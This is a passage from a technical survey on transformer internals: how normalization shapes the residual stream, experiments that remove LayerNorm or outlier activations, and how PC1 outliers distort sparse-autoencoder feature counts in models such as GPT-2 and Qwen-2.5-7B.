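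Because the gain differs between coordinates, it also turns vectors. RMSNorm on its own doesn't change a vector's direction, so any rotation in a Llama model comes from the gain. According to Gupta and colleagues, the average rotation in Llama-3-8B is 20° before the attention blocks and 25° before the feed-forward blocks. This doesn't use up any feature directions, since

$$v \cdot (\gamma \odot x) = (\gamma \odot v) \cdot x$$

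so a probe can adjust for the gain exactly, unless the gain is zero in some coordinate.

### A stream that grows with depth

In a pre-norm model, the stream tends to get longer as blocks add to it. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a simple model of this growth. If *L* blocks each write an independent random vector of length 1, the expected squared length of their sum is

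$$\mathbb{E}\,\|h_1 + \dots + h_L\|^2 = L$$

After 64 blocks (32 layers), the stream has a length of about 8, so normalization reduces each write to about an eighth of the vector's length.

This dilution affects early and late writes equally, so early writes make up a smaller share of the stream than late ones only if later blocks write longer vectors. The same paper argues that later blocks must do so, because the next block needs to write a vector of length about $\sqrt{L}$ to change the stream substantially. In its experiments, the outputs did grow with depth. The paper attributes this mainly to the gains, because regularization keeps the weights themselves small.

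Normalization can greatly weaken early writes. Suppose each block adds a vector that is perpendicular to the stream and equal to it in length. The squared length of the stream then doubles with every block, so after ten blocks, a feature written before them has 1/32 of its original strength in the normalized copy. The features keep their directions, so the model loses no room for them. But an early feature becomes harder to read because its signal shrinks relative to the interference from later writes. A later block that uses the feature can amplify it again.

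If later blocks don't write longer vectors, each write turns the stream less as the stream grows. A perpendicular write of length 1 turns a stream of length 1 by 45° but a stream of length 8 by only 7°, so a long stream makes early writes harder to overwrite even though it dilutes them. Researchers call the resulting weakness of deep layers the curse of depth. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) compared models of the same width with 12 to 32 layers. The deeper models had higher variance in the last layer, and their layers were less useful and more redundant.

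Keeping the length fixed doesn't prevent dilution. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Sphere Retraction Normalizations*, confine the stream to a sphere. They take the part of a block's output that is perpendicular to the stream, *z*, and use it to rotate the stream without changing its length. One version of the update is

$$h_{\text{new}} = \|h\|\,\frac{h + \alpha z}{\|h + \alpha z\|}$$

where *α* is a learned step size. A rotation by 45° multiplies the old content by 0.71, and ten of them leave 1/32 of it, exactly as in the growing stream. Early writes fade because later ones turn the vector, whether or not it gets longer.

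Keeping the residual stream on a sphere limits the size of every coordinate, which pre-norm doesn't do. Zhang and colleagues trained small GPT models on up to 6.55 billion tokens, and their designs had a lower loss than pre-norm at 24 and 36 layers. At that scale, at least, a model doesn't need an unbounded stream to predict text well.

### Normalizing what the blocks write

Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested the role of normalization more directly in March 2026. They varied only the normalization in their 7-billion-parameter model and trained each version on 100 billion tokens.

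Sandwich normalization keeps the RMSNorm at the input of each block and adds another at its output, so that every write to the stream has a limited size. The query-key variant also normalizes the output, but at the input it normalizes only the queries and keys that determine attention. DynamicTanh replaces normalization with a function that acts on each coordinate separately:

$$\text{DynamicTanh}(x) = \gamma \odot \tanh(\alpha x) + \beta$$

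The sink ratio in the table is the share of attention heads that have a sink.

| Design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich, query-key variant | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

All three alternatives greatly reduced the massive activations without raising perplexity. Sandwich normalization lowered perplexity by 0.3, whereas doubling the pre-norm model's learning rate changed it by only 0.1. Larger massive activations weren't associated with better predictions among the pre-norm models either. Without weight decay, the largest value rose to 12,275 and perplexity to 10.4.

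These results show that pre-norm enables the spikes by leaving the writes unbounded. In the pre-norm model, one feed-forward block can add thousands to a coordinate. In a sandwich model of width 4,096 with gains of 1, a single write can add at most 64. Reaching 520 would require at least nine writes to the same coordinate or some gains well above 1.

The query-key variant has the smallest outliers. Sun, Canziani and colleagues take this to confirm that models produce massive activations mainly to influence queries and keys. Another explanation is that the values and the feed-forward blocks in this design take the stream as input without normalization. A massive activation would reach them at full size, so training would tend to suppress it.

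DynamicTanh transforms each coordinate separately, so an outlier can't shrink the rest of the vector. With *α* = 0.5 and no gain or shift, it turns 3,000 into 1 and an ordinary value of 1 into 0.46. The model with DynamicTanh still had the most sinks of the four, so its sinks must form in some other way.

#### A conflicting result

Qiu and colleagues found that DynamicTanh performed much worse than normalization. In models with 2 billion parameters trained on 120 billion tokens, the loss was 2.216 with DynamicTanh and 1.964 with RMSNorm, which makes perplexity about 29% higher with DynamicTanh. However, DynamicTanh reduced the largest activation from 6,000 to 73.

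Different learning rates may explain part of the conflict. Qiu and colleagues trained their standard model at 0.0043. With DynamicTanh, training diverged at that rate and at 0.001, and was stable only at 0.0005. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained their standard model at 0.0003, which may have been low enough to avoid instability. If so, part of the benefit of normalization is that it lets models train at higher rates.

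Qiu and colleagues instead attribute the higher loss to coordinates no longer being able to rescale one another. In their experiment, adding learned gates that could rescale the activations in attention and after DynamicTanh closed most of the gap. The loss was then 1.969, compared with 1.951 for a model with RMSNorm and similar gates. The gates also allowed a higher learning rate, so the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

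### The case for normalization

Normalization gives each block inputs of a predictable size. In Gupta and colleagues' sample, the longest activation vector in Llama-3-8B was 45 times as long as the average. The normalization layer before attention reduced this ratio to 1.6. Without normalization, a block's weights would have to work for inputs whose sizes differ enormously between tokens and change throughout training.

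Some researchers also credit normalization with preventing rank collapse, in which repeated averaging by attention makes all token vectors converge on one direction, though the evidence for this is weaker. *Signal Propagation in Transformers* (2022) found that the correlation between tokens rises much less with depth under pre-norm than under post-norm, and suggested that this helps pre-norm models scale to more layers. But both designs use normalization, so the comparison favors leaving the residual stream itself unnormalized. Scaling down the blocks' outputs according to network depth also kept the correlation stable.

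The unnormalized stream seems to matter most in very deep models. *LayerRoPE* (2026), which proposes an alternative design, compares several others at depths of up to 512 layers. Post-norm training diverged at 192 layers and above. Peri-norm, which like sandwich normalization normalizes both the input and the output of each block, got worse beyond 96 layers. Pre-norm improved up to 256 layers but got worse at 512. The good result for sandwich normalization at 7 billion parameters may therefore not carry over to much deeper networks.

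#### A use for the length

Normalization also gives a model a way to adjust its confidence. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) studied three "confidence neurons" in the last feed-forward block of GPT-2 Medium. These neurons have large output weights but little direct effect, because they shift the scores of all possible next tokens by about the same amount, which leaves the probabilities nearly unchanged.

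These neurons act through the division in the final normalization instead. They write a large vector to the residual stream, which increases its length, so the division shrinks everything else, including the differences between token scores. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 0, the first has a probability of 88%. Halving the scores lowers this to 73%. When Baroni and colleagues held each neuron at its average value, GPT-2 Medium's loss increased. The same change had no effect in a version of the model without LayerNorm.

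### Taking LayerNorm out of trained models

If normalization mainly helps training, a finished model might work without it. Stefan Heimersheim tested this on GPT-2 Small in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024), using 500 million tokens of further training to remove the LayerNorm layers. Baroni and colleagues, including Heimersheim, extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters.

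Baroni and colleagues replaced each token's standard deviation in the normalization layers with one fixed number, the average over many tokens. The mean subtraction, gain and shift stayed, but together they now apply the same linear map to every token. Removing all the normalization layers at once broke the model, so they removed them one by one and let the model recover after each step. They also added a penalty for differences in standard deviation between tokens.

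Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, phase out all the chosen layers together. For RMSNorm, each layer computes a mixture

$$g\,\text{RMSNorm}(x) + (1 - g)\,c\,(\tilde{\gamma} \odot x)$$

where *c* is a fixed number and $\tilde{\gamma}$ is a second learned gain. During training, *g* falls gradually from 1 to 0. They used the corresponding formula for LayerNorm on GPT-2. The table gives the loss on held-out web text after fine-tuning.

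| GPT-2 size | LayerNorm kept | Removed one by one | Phased out except the last | All phased out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 3.058 | 3.069 |
| Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.755 | 2.772 |
| Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.628 | 2.623 |
| XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.514 | 2.531 |

Removing LayerNorm raised the loss by at most 0.07. Baroni and colleagues found that longer fine-tuning didn't eliminate this increase, so LayerNorm seems to provide a small lasting benefit.

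Removing LayerNorm also removed the first token's unusually long vector. In GPT-2 Medium with LayerNorm, this vector grows in length from about 500 to 3,600 in layer 3. Without LayerNorm, its length stays between about 300 and 500 in every layer. The penalty encourages this, but Baroni and colleagues saw the same change in runs without the penalty. Since the first token causes nearly all of the apparent collapse in GPT-2, we expect PC1's share of the variance to fall sharply in the models without LayerNorm. The attention sinks mostly survived, and the share of heads with a sink on the first token fell only from 55% to 45%.

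The models without LayerNorm were less reliable in other ways. GPT-2 Medium became overconfident, which is consistent with losing its confidence neurons, although Baroni and colleagues suspect other causes as well. On the Pile, a more varied text dataset, their GPT-2 XL had an average loss of 130, compared with 2.4 for the original. A handful of sequences caused the high average, and the median loss was 1.09, close to the original's 1.01. Kanavalau and colleagues' versions of GPT-2 XL had average losses of 2.5 and 2.7 on the same text, so removing LayerNorm doesn't have to cause such failures.

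#### The last normalization layer

Kanavalau and colleagues found that the final normalization, just before the unembedding, has a separate role. It makes the scores independent of the stream's length, so the model can't reduce its loss merely by lengthening the last vector. Without it, this shortcut opens up. If *h* is the last vector, $z_i$ the score of token *i*, $p_i$ its probability and *y* the correct token, the gradient of the loss $\ell$ satisfies

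$$\nabla_h \ell \cdot h = \sum_i p_i z_i - z_y$$

Without a final normalization layer, lengthening the final residual vector *h* lowers the loss whenever the correct token has the highest score, so each step of gradient descent makes *h* longer. For example, doubling two tokens' scores from 2 and 0 to 4 and 0 lowers the loss from 0.13 to 0.02 if the first token is correct, although the model has learned nothing new. In small models trained without this layer, the scores grew rapidly. A penalty that held the length of *h* near a fixed target largely stopped the growth.

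With this penalty, Kanavalau and colleagues also phased out normalization while training small models (8 layers, 1 to 30 million parameters) from scratch on children's stories. Loss was 0.7% to 1.5% higher without the internal normalization layers, and 0.8% to 1.8% higher without any normalization layers.

All of these models started training with normalization, and the largest is GPT-2 XL. They show that a trained network can keep most of its performance without dividing by a length that varies from token to token. It doesn't follow that a much larger model could be trained without normalization from the start, and the divergence in Qiu and colleagues' DynamicTanh runs suggests that this would be harder.

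## What happens when models are trained without outliers?

Models trained without large outliers predict text about as well as ordinary models of the same width. This is evidence against the idea that outliers waste much of the residual stream. If outliers made a stream thousands of coordinates wide work like one with only a handful, training without them would be like widening the model many times over, and the loss should drop sharply.

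Sandwich normalization and DynamicTanh also shrink outliers, but they change the blocks' inputs or outputs. Changes to attention or the optimizer therefore give a cleaner test of what happens without outliers.

### Letting attention heads do nothing

A head with nothing to contribute normally puts its attention on a sink, which models often create with massive activations. Gated attention gives the head another option by multiplying its output *o* by a gate between 0 and 1:

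$$o_{\text{new}} = \sigma(W_g h) \odot o$$

Here *h* is the token's normalized activation vector, $W_g$ is a learned matrix and *σ* is the sigmoid function. When the gate is near 0, the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) reports no attention sinks in models trained with such gates on 3.5 trillion tokens.

The gate has to respond to the token's current activation. In the 7-billion-parameter model of Sun, Canziani and colleagues, adding one such gate per head cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 186 and the share of heads with a sink from 46% to 6%. When the gates instead used the same learned values for every token, the largest activation was 1,884 and 41% of heads had a sink. Perplexity was 10.1 in all three models.

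Gating works better against massive activations than against outlier dimensions. In Qiu and colleagues' 2-billion-parameter model, it lowered the largest activation only from 6,000 to 2,800, and the remaining outliers were mainly outlier dimensions.

Another approach changes the softmax function, which turns a head's scores $s_i$ into attention weights. Softmax-1 adds 1 to the denominator:

$$a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{1 + \sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

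The extra 1 in softmax-1's denominator acts like an additional token with a score of 0 and no content. If twenty tokens all score −4, ordinary softmax gives each of them 5% of the attention, while softmax-1 gives each 1.3%, for a total of 27%. In a GPT-2 model with 130 million parameters, Kaul and colleagues found that using softmax-1 cut the first token's largest activation, averaged over layers, from 7,018 to 1,134. For the other tokens, the same average fell only from 1,015 to 968.

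*Softpick* (2025) reports a sink rate of 48% with ordinary softmax, 24% with softmax-1, 19% with a learned sink like the one in GPT-OSS, and 5% with gated attention.

### Changing the optimizer

To shrink the outliers on the other tokens, Kaul and colleagues replaced Adam, whose separate scaling of each weight favors the coordinate axes. Their optimizer, OrthoAdam, rotates the gradient *g* by a fixed random matrix *Q*, applies Adam's rule there and rotates the resulting step back:

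$$\text{step} = Q^\top\,\text{Adam}(Q\,g)$$

Together with softmax-1, OrthoAdam reduced the kurtosis of a 1.4-billion-parameter model to 3, the value for a Gaussian. OrthoAdam was not enough by itself. In tests on a 130-million-parameter model, kurtosis was 3 with softmax-1 and a single normalization gain for the whole vector, but 323 with ordinary softmax and 381 with the usual separate gain for each coordinate.

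The first token no longer seems to create a large direction, though one from another source could still be spread over all the coordinates. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the first token's largest value fell from eight times that of the other tokens to 1.4 times. When coordinates look Gaussian, the largest coordinate grows in proportion to the vector's length, so the first token's vector was probably not much longer than the others.

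Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, used the optimizer Muon. It approximately sets all the singular values of a gradient matrix to 1:

$$G = U \Sigma V^\top \;\mapsto\; U V^\top$$

Muon gives every direction in the gradient an equally large step, however the axes are oriented. In Park and colleagues' experiments, Muon alone barely reduced the outliers, with an excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) of 1,575, compared with 1,819 for Adam. Other parts of training still depended on the coordinate axes, because the normalization layers had a separate gain for each coordinate and Adam still trained the embeddings. Park and colleagues then used a single gain in each normalization layer and added a learned matrix that mixes the embeddings' coordinates, which lowered the excess kurtosis to 0.04. With only one of these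 changes, it was 67 or 703, depending on which. They later trained a model this way on a trillion tokens, and no outliers formed.

These models still had attention sinks. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) describes the same result in a toy task, where replacing Adam with gradient descent removed the massive activations but not the sinks.

### Comparing the losses

The table gives the largest activation for the first four rows and the excess kurtosis for the last two. We converted Qiu and colleagues' losses to perplexity. The studies used different texts, so perplexities are comparable only within a row.

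| Change | Parameters | Training | Outliers before | Outliers after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated attention (Qiu and colleagues) | 2B | 120B tokens | 6,000 | 2,800 | 7.13 | 7.08 |
| Gated attention and gates after normalization (Qiu and colleagues) | 2B | 120B tokens | 6,000 | 430 | 7.13 | 7.04 |
| Gated attention, one gate per coordinate (Sun, Canziani and colleagues) | 7B | 100B tokens | 3,818 | 202 | 10.1 | 10.0 |
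| Softmax-1 and OrthoAdam (Kaul and colleagues) | 1.4B | 600,000 steps | 56,798 | 182 | 13.44 | 13.33 |
| Muon alone (Park and colleagues) | 1.4B | 100B tokens | 1,819 | 1,575 | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| Muon, single gain and embedding matrix (Park and colleagues) | 1.4B | 100B tokens | 1,819 | 0.04 | 11.4 | 11.2 |

The largest improvement, in the last row, lowers the loss by about 0.02. By comparison, doubling the training data lowered the perplexity of Sun, Canziani and colleagues' model from 10.1 to 9.5, which is a drop in loss of 0.06. Some of the smaller differences may be chance variation between training runs.

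Even these gains may not come from the space freed by removing outliers. Qiu and colleagues also tried a single gate for the whole vector after each normalization. It reduced the outlier dimensions about as much as one gate per coordinate did, but the loss stayed close to that of the model without the gate. The benefit therefore seems to come from adjusting each coordinate separately rather than from removing outliers. The same probably applies to their 24-billion-parameter model, where gates for each coordinate raised the average score on 11 benchmarks from 52.7 to 54.8. A single math test accounts for over a third of that increase.

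Capping the activations made the models worse. Without gated attention, training diverged with a cap of 100, and a cap of 1,000 raised the loss from 1.964 to 1.970. With gated attention, even a cap of 10 raised the loss only from 1.957 to 1.960. The gated model capped at 10 therefore predicted text slightly better than the uncapped standard model, whose activations reach 6,000.

These comparisons rule out a large waste of width, but they can't detect a few wasted directions out of thousands. Loss is also a poor way to count features, because rare ones barely affect it. If a thousand features were each active on one token in a million, and each lowered the loss on those tokens by 1, together they would lower the average loss by only 0.001. At these scales, models don't need outliers, and removing them frees little capacity that the models can use, but the comparisons don't show how many features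 models with or without outliers hold.

Models trained without outliers can also perform worse in other ways even when their loss equals that of standard models. *Is It a Free Lunch for Removing Outliers during Pretraining?* (Liao and Monz, 2024) examined clipped softmax, a variant of softmax that lets attention weights reach exactly zero. At full precision, models trained with it did worse when fine-tuned for other tasks or tested on texts of a different length from the training texts.

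Removing outliers most clearly improves performance at low numerical precision. When Kaul and colleagues rounded the weights of their 1.4-billion-parameter models to 4 bits, perplexity rose from 13.4 to 3,578 for the standard model but only from 13.3 to 13.6 for the model without outliers. In their trillion-token comparison, Park and colleagues rounded both the weights and the activations to 4 bits. Their model without outliers then averaged 35.7% on ten benchmarks, compared with 26.5% for the Adam model.

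### Training settings

Ordinary training settings also change the size of outliers, but with no consistent effect on prediction. In Sun, Canziani and colleagues' tests of these settings, the model trained at a quarter of the standard learning rate had the smallest outliers, with a largest activation of 1,447, but also the worst perplexity, at 11.8.

Two other models had almost the same largest activation, about 1,850, but very different perplexities. The one trained on twice as much data reached 9.5, while the one that used a slower running average of squared gradients in Adam reached only 10.7. Both changes affect learning in many ways, so these results are weaker evidence about wasted width than the results from changing attention.

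### A protected output channel

Outliers might form because one stream has to serve as both a workspace and the final answer. Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, tested this in June 2026 by giving models a second stream. Blocks can write to and erase from the working stream *D*, but they can only add to the protected stream *C*:

$$C_{\text{new}} = C + c\,P(D)$$

The gate *c* lies between 0 and 1, and *P* is a learned map that starts as the identity. By the end of training, the unembedding takes only *C* as input. If the double role caused the outliers, *C* should have none.

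Vemula trained models with 160 and 290 million parameters. The table shows the most prominent coordinate in the larger models. Relative size is the coordinate's average absolute value divided by that of the median coordinate. The last column gives the coordinate's size on the first token divided by its size across all tokens.

| Stream | Relative size | Share of layers where it is the largest | First token compared with all tokens |
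|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 28.3 | 92% | 1.01 |
| Standard model with normalized queries and keys | 6.8 | 50% | 0.13 |
| Working stream *D* | 17.8 | 50% | 2.63 |
| Protected stream *C* | 7.0 | 58% | 3.36 |
| Protected stream *C*, stronger penalty on writing | 6.3 | 96% | 4.69 |

An outlier formed in *C*, and penalizing writes to *C* more strongly made the outlier more persistent. Vemula concludes that models rely on the feature and rebuild it wherever they read out their answer.

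A simpler explanation is that the model copies the outlier from *D* to *C*, since *C* receives its content from *D* and the outlier occupies coordinate 22 in both streams. The blocks also still read mainly from *D*, so any role that outliers play in attention remains.

The outlier in *C* is also much smaller than a typical massive activation. On the first token, it is roughly 24 times the size of the median coordinate, whereas the usual definition requires about 1,000 times. It also differs from the outlier in the standard model, where the most prominent coordinate is no larger on the first token than on other tokens.

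The experiment shows that separating the two roles isn't enough to prevent outliers, at least in small models with one training run per design. It also adds to the evidence on capacity, because the relative size of the outlier varied fourfold between designs while perplexity stayed between 55.4 and 57.7.

### Training directly for isotropy

One can train a model to use its directions more evenly instead of removing its outliers. *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers* tested three ways to do this while fine-tuning pretrained models. Cosine regularization penalizes similarity between output embeddings. Spectrum control pushes the singular values of the output matrix towards a slowly falling curve. A flow model learns an invertible map from the activations to an isotropic Gaussian.

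None of these methods helped consistently. On the language-understanding benchmark GLUE, only two of about 100 comparisons showed a statistically significant improvement, roughly what chance would produce. Spectrum control made a translation model's output embeddings almost perfectly isotropic, but the model's English–Romanian BLEU score fell from 26.2 to 22.9. On some GLUE tasks, models trained with spectrum control always gave the same answer.

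Failures in fine-tuning are weaker evidence than the pretraining experiments, because a pretrained network has already adapted to an uneven geometry and imposing a different one can destroy useful structure.

Making the activations less isotropic may even help. In *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, Rudman and Eickhoff control isotropy during fine-tuning by adding a penalty based on a version of IsoScore, computed over the activations of all layers together. Mickus and colleagues report that Rudman and Eickhoff found reducing isotropy beneficial on a wide range of tasks.

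Mickus and colleagues explain this by a conflict between isotropy and the clusters that classifiers need. In their derivation, isotropy requires making the sum of all squared distances as large as possible:

$$\sum_{x,\,y} \|x - y\|^2$$

This would push points with the same label apart. But the sum measures total variance, not how evenly that variance is spread across directions. Doubling every coordinate quadruples the sum but leaves IsoScore unchanged, so the derivation doesn't prove a general conflict. A conflict does arise when a task has only a few labels, as most fine-tuning tasks do.

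Kudrjashov, Karpik and Klyshinsky (2025), in *Shrink the longest*, avoid this conflict with a penalty that encourages even distances only within each class. When they fine-tuned BERT to judge whether sentences are grammatical, the penalty cut PC1's share of the variance from 66% to 47% and raised the score from 0.575 to 0.588. A version that didn't filter out irrelevant distances cut the share almost as much, to 48%, but scored 0.572, so the more even spread doesn't explain the improvement. On a paraphrase task, the filtered version cut the share from 73% to 48%, and the score fell slightly, from 0.892 to 0.889.

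Isotropy has helped more in tasks that rank vectors by similarity, such as searching documents or matching sentences across languages. Mickus and colleagues suggest that clusters hurt performance on these tasks because cosine similarity changes abruptly from one cluster to another.

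## How do outliers distort the search for features?

Researchers mostly use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to list or count a model's features. An SAE rebuilds each activation from a few directions in a large dictionary. When one outlier direction holds most of the variance, an SAE can get an almost perfect reconstruction score while missing much of what lies in the other directions. The directions that look most important can also arise by chance in a single training run.

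An SAE converts an activation *x* into a list of coefficients *z*, most of them zero, and rebuilds the activation from them:

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(\text{ReLU}(W(x - c) + b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = c + \sum_j z_j d_j$$

TopK keeps the *k* largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero. This version comes from *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). Training adjusts the matrix *W*, the offsets *b* and *c*, and the directions $d_j$ to reduce the squared error $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$. Each $d_j$ has length 1 and is a guess at one of the model's representation vectors. We call the dictionary's entries latents because they are only candidates for features.

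### One direction, many latents

Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on the middle layers of their ten models. Each dictionary had four times as many latents as the stream has dimensions, with 64 active per token. They trained up to five SAEs per model, differing only in random seed. To rank the latents by importance, they set each one to zero and measured how much the model's loss increased. They counted a latent as recurring if its cosine similarity to a direction from another run was at least 0.7.

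In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 random ones. The last column of the table is for SAEs trained after removing PC1 from the activations.

| Model | Recurring, whole dictionary | Recurring, top 50 | Recurring, top 50, PC1 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46.6% | 5.5% | 73.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 62.9% | 6.0% | 92.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 47.8% | 6.0% | 99.5% |
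| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.2% | 39.5% | 94.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 58.1% | 87.0% | 93.5% |

This happens because an SAE can rebuild a single direction in infinitely many ways. Suppose the activation to rebuild is *a* times *v*, where *v* is PC1. One latent along *v* with coefficient *a* is enough. But two latents at 60° on either side of *v* also work. If *u* is any direction perpendicular to *v*, then

$$d_\pm = \tfrac{1}{2}\,v \pm \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\,u, \qquad a\,d_+ + a\,d_- = a\,v$$

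The parts along *u* cancel. A second run might use a different direction perpendicular to both *v* and *u*, and its latents would have a cosine similarity of only 0.25 to those of the first run. TopK limits the number of active latents but not the size of their coefficients, so it doesn't favor either solution.

Such latents look important because deleting one of them breaks the cancellation. Without $d_+$, the rebuilt vector is $a\,d_-$, which has a false component of $0.87a$ along $u$. If $a$ is 3,000, that component is about 2,600, far larger than the component ordinary tokens have along $u$.

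Delisle and Tan found 38 to 106 of these partly aligned latents in each model, about 1% of the active ones. In GPT-2, they made up 94% of the top 50. Deleting only the part of each top-50 latent perpendicular to PC1 did 97% as much damage as deleting the whole latent, as we would expect if the damage came from broken cancellation.

They also tested a penalty on the sum of the coefficients. It should favor a single aligned latent, which needs a coefficient of *a*, over the 60° pair, whose coefficients must add up to 2*a*. In GPT-2, the penalty raised the share of the top 50 latents that recur across runs from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in reconstruction. However, the number of partly aligned latents rose from 65 to about 1,300, so the penalty doesn't make runs agree simply by replacing many latents with one.

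The first token causes most of the distortion in GPT-2. When Delisle and Tan left it out of the importance ranking but kept the same dictionaries, 70% of the top 50 features recurred.

### How 99.96% can hide 33%

The usual score for an SAE is the share of variance it explains. Let $E_{\text{total}}$ be the unexplained fraction of all the variance, and let $E_{\text{PC1}}$ and $E_{\text{rest}}$ be the unexplained fractions along PC1 and outside it. If PC1 holds a share $p_1$ of the variance, then

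$$E_{\text{total}} = p_1 E_{\text{PC1}} + (1 - p_1)\,E_{\text{rest}}$$

SAEs rebuild PC1 almost exactly, because errors there are so costly. The first term is therefore close to zero, which leaves

$$E_{\text{rest}} \approx \frac{E_{\text{total}}}{1 - p_1}$$

In Qwen-2.5-7B, PC1 accounts for a share $p_1$ = 99.888% of the total variance, so the factor $1/(1 - p_1)$ is about 890. The SAE explains 99.96% of the total variance but leaves 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. An SAE that reconstructed only PC1 would explain 99.9% of the total variance. In GPT-2, the factor is 32, so an unexplained 0.44% of the total variance becomes 14% of the variance outside PC1.

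Many published SAEs avoid most of this problem because of how their developers prepare the activations. For example, OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 first rescale every vector to the same length. Delisle and Tan found that for these SAEs, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, the error outside PC1 was typically only 2% to 5% higher than the total error. For the newer Gemma Scope 2, it was about twice as high.

### Removing PC1 before training

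Delisle and Tan correct for the outlier direction by subtracting each activation's PC1 component, training the SAE on what remains and adding the component back afterwards. The error outside PC1 fell by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B but by only 1% to 5% in the other models. Inserting the SAE into Qwen-2.5-7B raised the model's loss by 0.115 without the correction and by 0.065 with it.

Qwen-2.5-7B benefits most because PC1 takes up so many of its latents. On tokens with very long vectors, about 63 of the 64 active latents are at least partly aligned with PC1 in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B. On ordinary tokens, the number is 1 to 3 in GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B but 27 in Qwen-2.5-7B, which leaves 37 for everything else.

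For an existing SAE, it is enough to exclude latents with more than 1% of their squared length along PC1 from the ranking. In one test, Delisle and Tan tried to switch Pythia-1.4B's preferred verb between "is" and "are" using five latents picked from the top 50. This worked 32% of the time with the filtered ranking and never with the original.

The correction fixes the top of the ranking but not the dictionary as a whole. With or without PC1, only 44% to 68% of all latents recur in another run, so most of the disagreement between runs must have other causes. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found a lower rate of 30% in a dictionary of 131,000 latents for a feed-forward network in Llama 3 8B.

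### Latents that are active all the time

Some SAE latents are active on 10% to 50% of tokens, although SAEs are supposed to find sparse features. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) studied these dense latents in Gemma 2 2B and found that they tend to come in pairs with opposite directions. One pair reconstructs most of PC1, whatever the dictionary size or the number of active latents.

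The pairs arise because coefficients can't be negative. If activations vary both ways along a direction, the SAE needs one latent for positive values and another for negative ones. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) solves the case of a single number exactly. The best SAE uses one latent if the number is rarely nonzero and two opposite latents if it is usually nonzero. The pairs disappear when an SAE allows negative coefficients.

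Most dense latents have little to do with PC1. Some track a token's position in the sentence, and others adjust the model's confidence through the final normalization. To check whether dense latents are artifacts of training, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues removed the directions spanned by these latents from the activations and trained a new SAE, which learned far fewer dense latents. Removing the directions spanned by the same number of ordinary latents didn't have this effect. Dense latents therefore reflect something in the residual stream, although the researchers could explain fewer than half of them.

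### Rescaling every direction

Whitening goes further than removing PC1, because it gives every principal component the same variance. If $e_i$ is the *i*-th component and $\lambda_i$ its variance, the SAE receives

$$y_i = \frac{e_i \cdot (x - \mu)}{\sqrt{\lambda_i + \epsilon}}$$

where *μ* is the mean activation and *ε* is a small constant. Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, tested this on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. They measured how well a single latent could answer yes-or-no questions about a text. Whitening raised accuracy from about 75% to 81%, but the explained variance fell by about four percentage points. Two tests of whether latents isolate individual concepts improved clearly only for SAEs that use a penalty instead of TopK.

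The gain in accuracy probably doesn't come from PC1. On a similar test with the same two models, Delisle and Tan found that removing PC1 alone changed single-latent accuracy by less than one point. Equalizing the weaker directions seems to matter more, though Sarawatula and Klindt point out that some of them may be noise.

Whitening improves reconstruction outside PC1 when PC1 is extreme. In Qwen-2.5-7B, it reduced the error there by 39%, about as much as removing PC1 did, but more than doubled the total error. In Gemma-2-2B, it slightly increased the error outside PC1.

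### Latents that never activate

A large dictionary can also contain many dead latents, which Wang and colleagues define as latents that stay inactive over 10 million tokens. They found many more dead latents where activations have a low effective rank. The table gives the percentage of dead latents in dictionaries of 32,768 latents for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Activations | Effective rank | 32 active per token | 64 active | 128 active |
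|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 7, attention output | 2,351 | 90.3% | 75.7% | 57.0% |
| Layer 7, residual stream | 3,664 | 6.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Layer 15, attention output | 2,506 | 79.9% | 54.7% | 25.6% |
| Layer 15, residual stream | 3,611 | 45.7% | 8.0% | 0.1% |
| Layer 23, attention output | 2,654 | 70.5% | 56.7% | 39.0% |
| Layer 23, residual stream | 3,634 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Effective rank can't be the only cause of the dead latents. The residual stream has almost the same effective rank in layers 15 and 23, but with 32 active latents, 46% of all latents are dead in one layer and 0.3% in the other. Massive activations are also an unlikely cause, because the training data leave out the start markers, which carry most of the massive activations in Llama.

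A likely explanation is that many latents start out pointing in directions where activations hardly vary. Such a latent rarely has one of the *k* largest coefficients, and unless it does, training can't adjust it. Wang and colleagues therefore start all latents inside the active subspace, which is spanned by the strongest principal components:

$$W_D \leftarrow W_D V V^\top$$

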